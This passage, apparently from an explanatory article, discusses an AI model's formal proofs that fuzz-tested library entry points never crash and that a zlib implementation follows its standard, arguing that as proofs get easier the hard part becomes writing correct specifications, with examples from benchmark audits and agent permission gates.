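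EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. At each one, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers use.

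The team could work at this scale partly because nobody had to decide what each library was for. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and the fuzz tests already expressed that in code. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. That is a much stronger property, but here too engineers had specified exactly what the program should do long before anyone tried to prove that it did.

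A company with a refund agent has no such standard. Claude could probably prove that the refund tool never crashes, but the tool might still pay the wrong customer every time. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Specifications are hard to get right even for small programming exercises. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 such exercises and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them. The benchmark's creators had accepted all of these specifications.

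Easier proofs will still help with gates. Developers could prove that the proxy in front of an agent never crashes on a malformed request, or that a fast policy engine always agrees with its specification, without spending years on it. They could also redo the proofs after every change to the code, which AWS's engineers found very laborious with their authorization engine. At PocketOS, however, the problem was that no one had decided what a token for web domains should be allowed to do.
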